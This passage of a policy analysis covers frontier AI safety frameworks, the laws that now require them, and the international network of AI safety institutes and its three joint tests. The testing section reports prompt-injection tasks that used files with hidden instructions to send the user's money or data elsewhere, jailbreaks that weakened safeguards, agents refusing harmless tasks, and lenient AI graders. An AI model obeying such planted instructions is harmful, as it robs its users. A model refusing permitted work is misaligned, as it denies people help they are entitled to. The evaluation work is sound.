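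OpenAI's dispute was over how to interpret its own framework. In February 2026 it classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which under the framework should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own goals. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two outside commentators, examined the wording and did not find it ambiguous. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

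Other companies have changed their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some weakened theirs without clear justification, although the companies had promised in Seoul to give reasons for changes.

Anthropic did give reasons for the most important revision so far. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had said it would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), summarises the company's argument that some promises make sense only if competitors match them. If Anthropic paused alone, it would fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. It now presents some of the more demanding protections as recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI stresses that Anthropic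 did not lower any existing safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes. The old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But any company that assesses its own systems faces the same problem, because the more it would lose by crossing a threshold, the stronger its incentive to find that it has not.

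Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise is debatable. It committed in Seoul to stop in the extreme case, and its own policy no longer includes that commitment. But the signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained why, and Anthropic explained its change.

### The laws that now require frameworks

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people behind the original scaling policies recalls hoping that lawmakers would treat companies' voluntary practices as a floor for regulation. California came closest to doing so with Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.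 As the Carnegie Endowment explains, the law also requires developers to report certain safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns.

In October 2025, Lawfare covered the law in *Governing Frontier AI*. Tran (2025) observed that the law formalises practices a few developers, such as Anthropic, already followed voluntarily, and extends them to companies that had not followed good practice. Tran does not mention the Seoul commitments but describes the move from voluntary practice to law that Wildeford had hoped for.

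The California law makes a company's framework enforceable but leaves the company to decide what to put in it. It also gives the state no systematic way to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write weaker ones. According to Gallagher, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, much less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy, that listed risk tiers but tied no binding safeguards to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, and Anthropic soon removed its commitment to pause.

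New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and its requirements are due to take effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but, like the Seoul commitments, doesn't protect whistleblowers.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable lets the European Commission fine them starting a year later. A provider can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. METR quotes a provision that signatories must define risk tiers that "are measurable", which is stricter than what the companies promised in Seoul.

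The American laws face federal opposition. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. In a July proposal, the FTC asserted that federal consumer law already overrides state laws that would require AI companies to deceive their customers. ICLE knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to comply with federal consumer law.

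## The international network of AI safety institutes

A company that writes its own safety framework usually tests its own models too, unless someone outside the company can test them. Governments had begun to develop the ability to test models at their AI safety institutes, and in the Seoul Statement of Intent they planned to link the institutes in an international network. The network now exists and has completed three joint tests, but it has no authority over any company.

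### What the Statement of Intent left open

In the Statement, as published by the UK government, the leaders of ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They intended to make their testing methods compatible, and listed steps that "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating tests together. A UK announcement carried by UKTIN, a British telecoms network, described the agreement more firmly, as having "committed nations to work together" to launch the international network. The Statement contains no such commitment, so a signatory could have stayed out of the network without breaking a promise.

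The leaders did not say who the "key partners" were, who would pay, whether there would be a secretariat or how members would make decisions. They also did not give the institutes a right to examine companies' models. Even governments were to share information about models with each other only "as appropriate".

Signing the Statement of Intent did not make a country a member of the network. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes how the US settled the first membership in September 2024. The US included Kenya, which had signed only the ministers' statement in Seoul, but not Germany and Italy, which had signed the Statement of Intent. The other first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

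CSIS saw the network as the logical next step after bilateral agreements between institutes, such as the one the US and the UK signed in April 2024. It called Seoul "a good start" toward wider cooperation, but members still had to decide the network's purpose. Most institutes were months old. The established ones typically had 20 to 30 staff and about $10 million a year, although the UK's had roughly £50 million.

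Because members had few people to spare, CSIS advised them to pick a handful of projects, agree on a common approach to testing and meet about every six months. It also said that members that contributed more should have a greater say, and that new members should first show that they could contribute. CSIS wanted the US to lead, partly because the practices the network developed would mostly affect American companies. Microsoft, one of the sixteen companies that made promises in Seoul, paid for the paper.

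### Meetings, members and names

The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as chair. In a mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as "a forum" and chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. The members again promised to share results only "as appropriate".

Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million at the meeting, according to a fact sheet from NIST (2024), the US standards agency that houses the American institute. The money was for research on the risks of AI-generated content, not for the network's own budget. The largest pledge for the first year, $3.8 million, came from USAID, the US foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration shut down in 2025.

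Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told the meeting that advancing AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do", TIME reported. Within a few months, governments began dropping the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025, days after declining to sign the Paris declaration, the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

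The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, while MLex's headline more bluntly described the network as "renamed without 'safety'".

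*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, argues that the US had withdrawn from joint testing and that the network's coordinating role was "increasingly nominal". The US led the first joint test but does not appear among the participants in the next two, which supports the first claim. The second claim looks too strong. The members, still including the US, met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice. It covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and get a model to show its full abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance builds on a NIST publication. Members had also met in Vancouver in July 2025, so they have kept roughly to the timetable CSIS suggested.

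The guidance is advice for outside evaluators, and no company has to submit to a test that follows it. The members had agreed on some of its principles in San Diego, including that evaluators should state their objective and make their work repeatable. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions they had not settled, such as how much evaluators should publish when the details of a test could help someone misuse a model.

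### What the members tested

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented facts and performance across languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore and UK | Four unnamed models | AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks |

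The first exercise, a pilot, mainly showed that small differences in how institutes ran a test could change the result. Such differences could make it hard for governments to apply a common risk threshold soon.

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran the tests, and reviewers judged whether the answers were safe. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. The report names both models but does not identify which one got which score, so customers could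 not use it to choose between them.

The third exercise was the largest. In Singapore's part, agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money or private data to someone else. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%.

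These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The institutes ran each test only once, and Seah and colleagues say the results were not the main point of the exercise.

The findings about grading may be more useful. Members had two other AI models judge the agents and compared the verdicts with human reviewers'. The AI judges disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the AI judges classified a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. An institute that relied on AI to grade such tests would miss some failures.

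The UK led the cybersecurity part, in which members tested two open models on hacking challenges. Giving the models twice as much text to work with produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment turned up in 13 to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated the models' abilities. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

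*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the participants' roles in all three exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Kenya progressed from reviewing answers to writing new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. They conclude that taking part in a test does not give an institute control over it. An institute that has never run the models may struggle to repeat a test at its own government's request.

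### Frazier's case for research before regulation

Lawfare published Frazier's research paper *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* between the Seoul summit and the San Francisco meeting. Frazier (2024) starts from the claim that governments are regulating AI before they understand its risks. Frazier instead wants a cycle in which researchers study the risks and turn their findings into recommendations, regulators act on them, and the regulation funds research into whatever remains unclear.

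Frazier takes car safety as his model. American insurers studied accidents and then crashed cars in laboratories, and regulators used the results to set standards. This came only after decades of avoidable deaths, and Frazier wants AI to reach that point sooner. In *Kevin Frazier on Prioritizing AI Research* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Patja, 2024), an episode of Lawfare's companion podcast, Alan Rozenshtein asked why the AI companies could not do the research themselves. Frazier answered that the profit motive would always override safety.

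Frazier thinks the research should be international because national bodies would be short of the money, expertise and independence it needs. A proposed US research resource would have initially cost $2.6 billion, yet it would have served mainly American users and been expected to help the US stay ahead in AI. An international body could pool money and computing power and hire from everywhere. Other countries would also be more likely to trust its findings.

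Frazier then compares two possible models. CERN, the European physics laboratory, brings researchers together to use shared machines. Twelve European countries with similar values founded it after the Second World War and barred it from military work. Frazier considers a CERN for AI unlikely because governments now see too much commercial and military value in AI to pool their resources in this way.

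The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is cheaper because it does no research of its own. Its experts review existing research, and its 195 member governments work by consensus. Frazier thinks this model would be more feasible for AI but would need changes. The IPCC relies on volunteers and takes six or seven years to complete each assessment, which is far too slow for AI. In 2017 it lost nearly half its annual funding when the US withdrew $2 million. An AI panel would need steadier funding and more experts from poorer countries.

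Frazier's paper does not discuss the Seoul summit, the safety institutes or the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. It does credit the UK with new grants for research on protecting society from AI, which the UK had announced on the second day of the summit. On the podcast, Frazier mentioned the institutes once, as a reason American and British researchers were already working together.

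The omission of the International Scientific Report matters most, because the report already did much of what Frazier wanted. It came out of Bletchley, and the signatories in Seoul intended to use it to guide their policies. The interim version was out when Frazier's paper appeared, and the first full version followed in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs its panel of experts, who review existing research much as the IPCC does. One difference is that the experts, not governments, have the final say over the text, and Frazier thinks governments are more likely to act on findings they helped to approve.

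The network is closer to CERN in that its members run experiments, but they have no shared laboratory and keep their own budgets, which may be why the network could be set up at all.

A serious objection to Frazier's plan is that companies could ignore the research. Frazier answers that regulators would not. The IPCC has no power over anyone either, but its first report helped bring about the UN's climate convention. This answer is reasonable for governments that are willing to act, but it does not help researchers who cannot get the evidence. Insurers could buy a car and crash it without asking the manufacturer, but nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model unless the company agrees. Frazier notes that OpenAI decided for itself what to disclose about GPT-4, but does not propose giving the international body a right to demand more. Meta, which like OpenAI made commitments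 at Seoul, helped fund the Lawfare series but had no say over the papers.

### What institutes can require and what companies allow

Members of the network cannot compel one another to share results or take part in tests, as the US absence showed. Membership also gives an institute no power over companies. CSIS found that only the EU's AI Office had a regulatory role, and that office's powers come from the EU's AI Act. The first institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, could not penalise a company or order it to pause a release, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026).

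The institutes can test some models before release because companies let them. By late 2024 the leading developers had all agreed to work with the US institute on testing, its director told CSIS. *Signals in the Noise* says the UK institute has better access than any other independent body. But companies can withdraw this access at any time, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out, and an institute that depends on their goodwill has a reason not to upset them. Neither the Statement of Intent nor the mission statement entitles other members to share the access one institute has negotiated.

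The network has been at least modestly meaningful for governments. Their institutes have tested models together, compared methods and written common guidance. Some of this might have happened anyway, since pairs of institutes were already cooperating before Seoul. There is little sign that the joint tests changed what companies did. The published results cover models that were already available, most with weights that anyone could download.

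Companies have since offered outsiders more access, but not through the network. By September 2026, several had called for independent evaluators to work inside frontier developers. More than 100 researchers and others welcomed the idea in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), provided that evaluators keep full editorial control and that their pay does not depend on their findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful.
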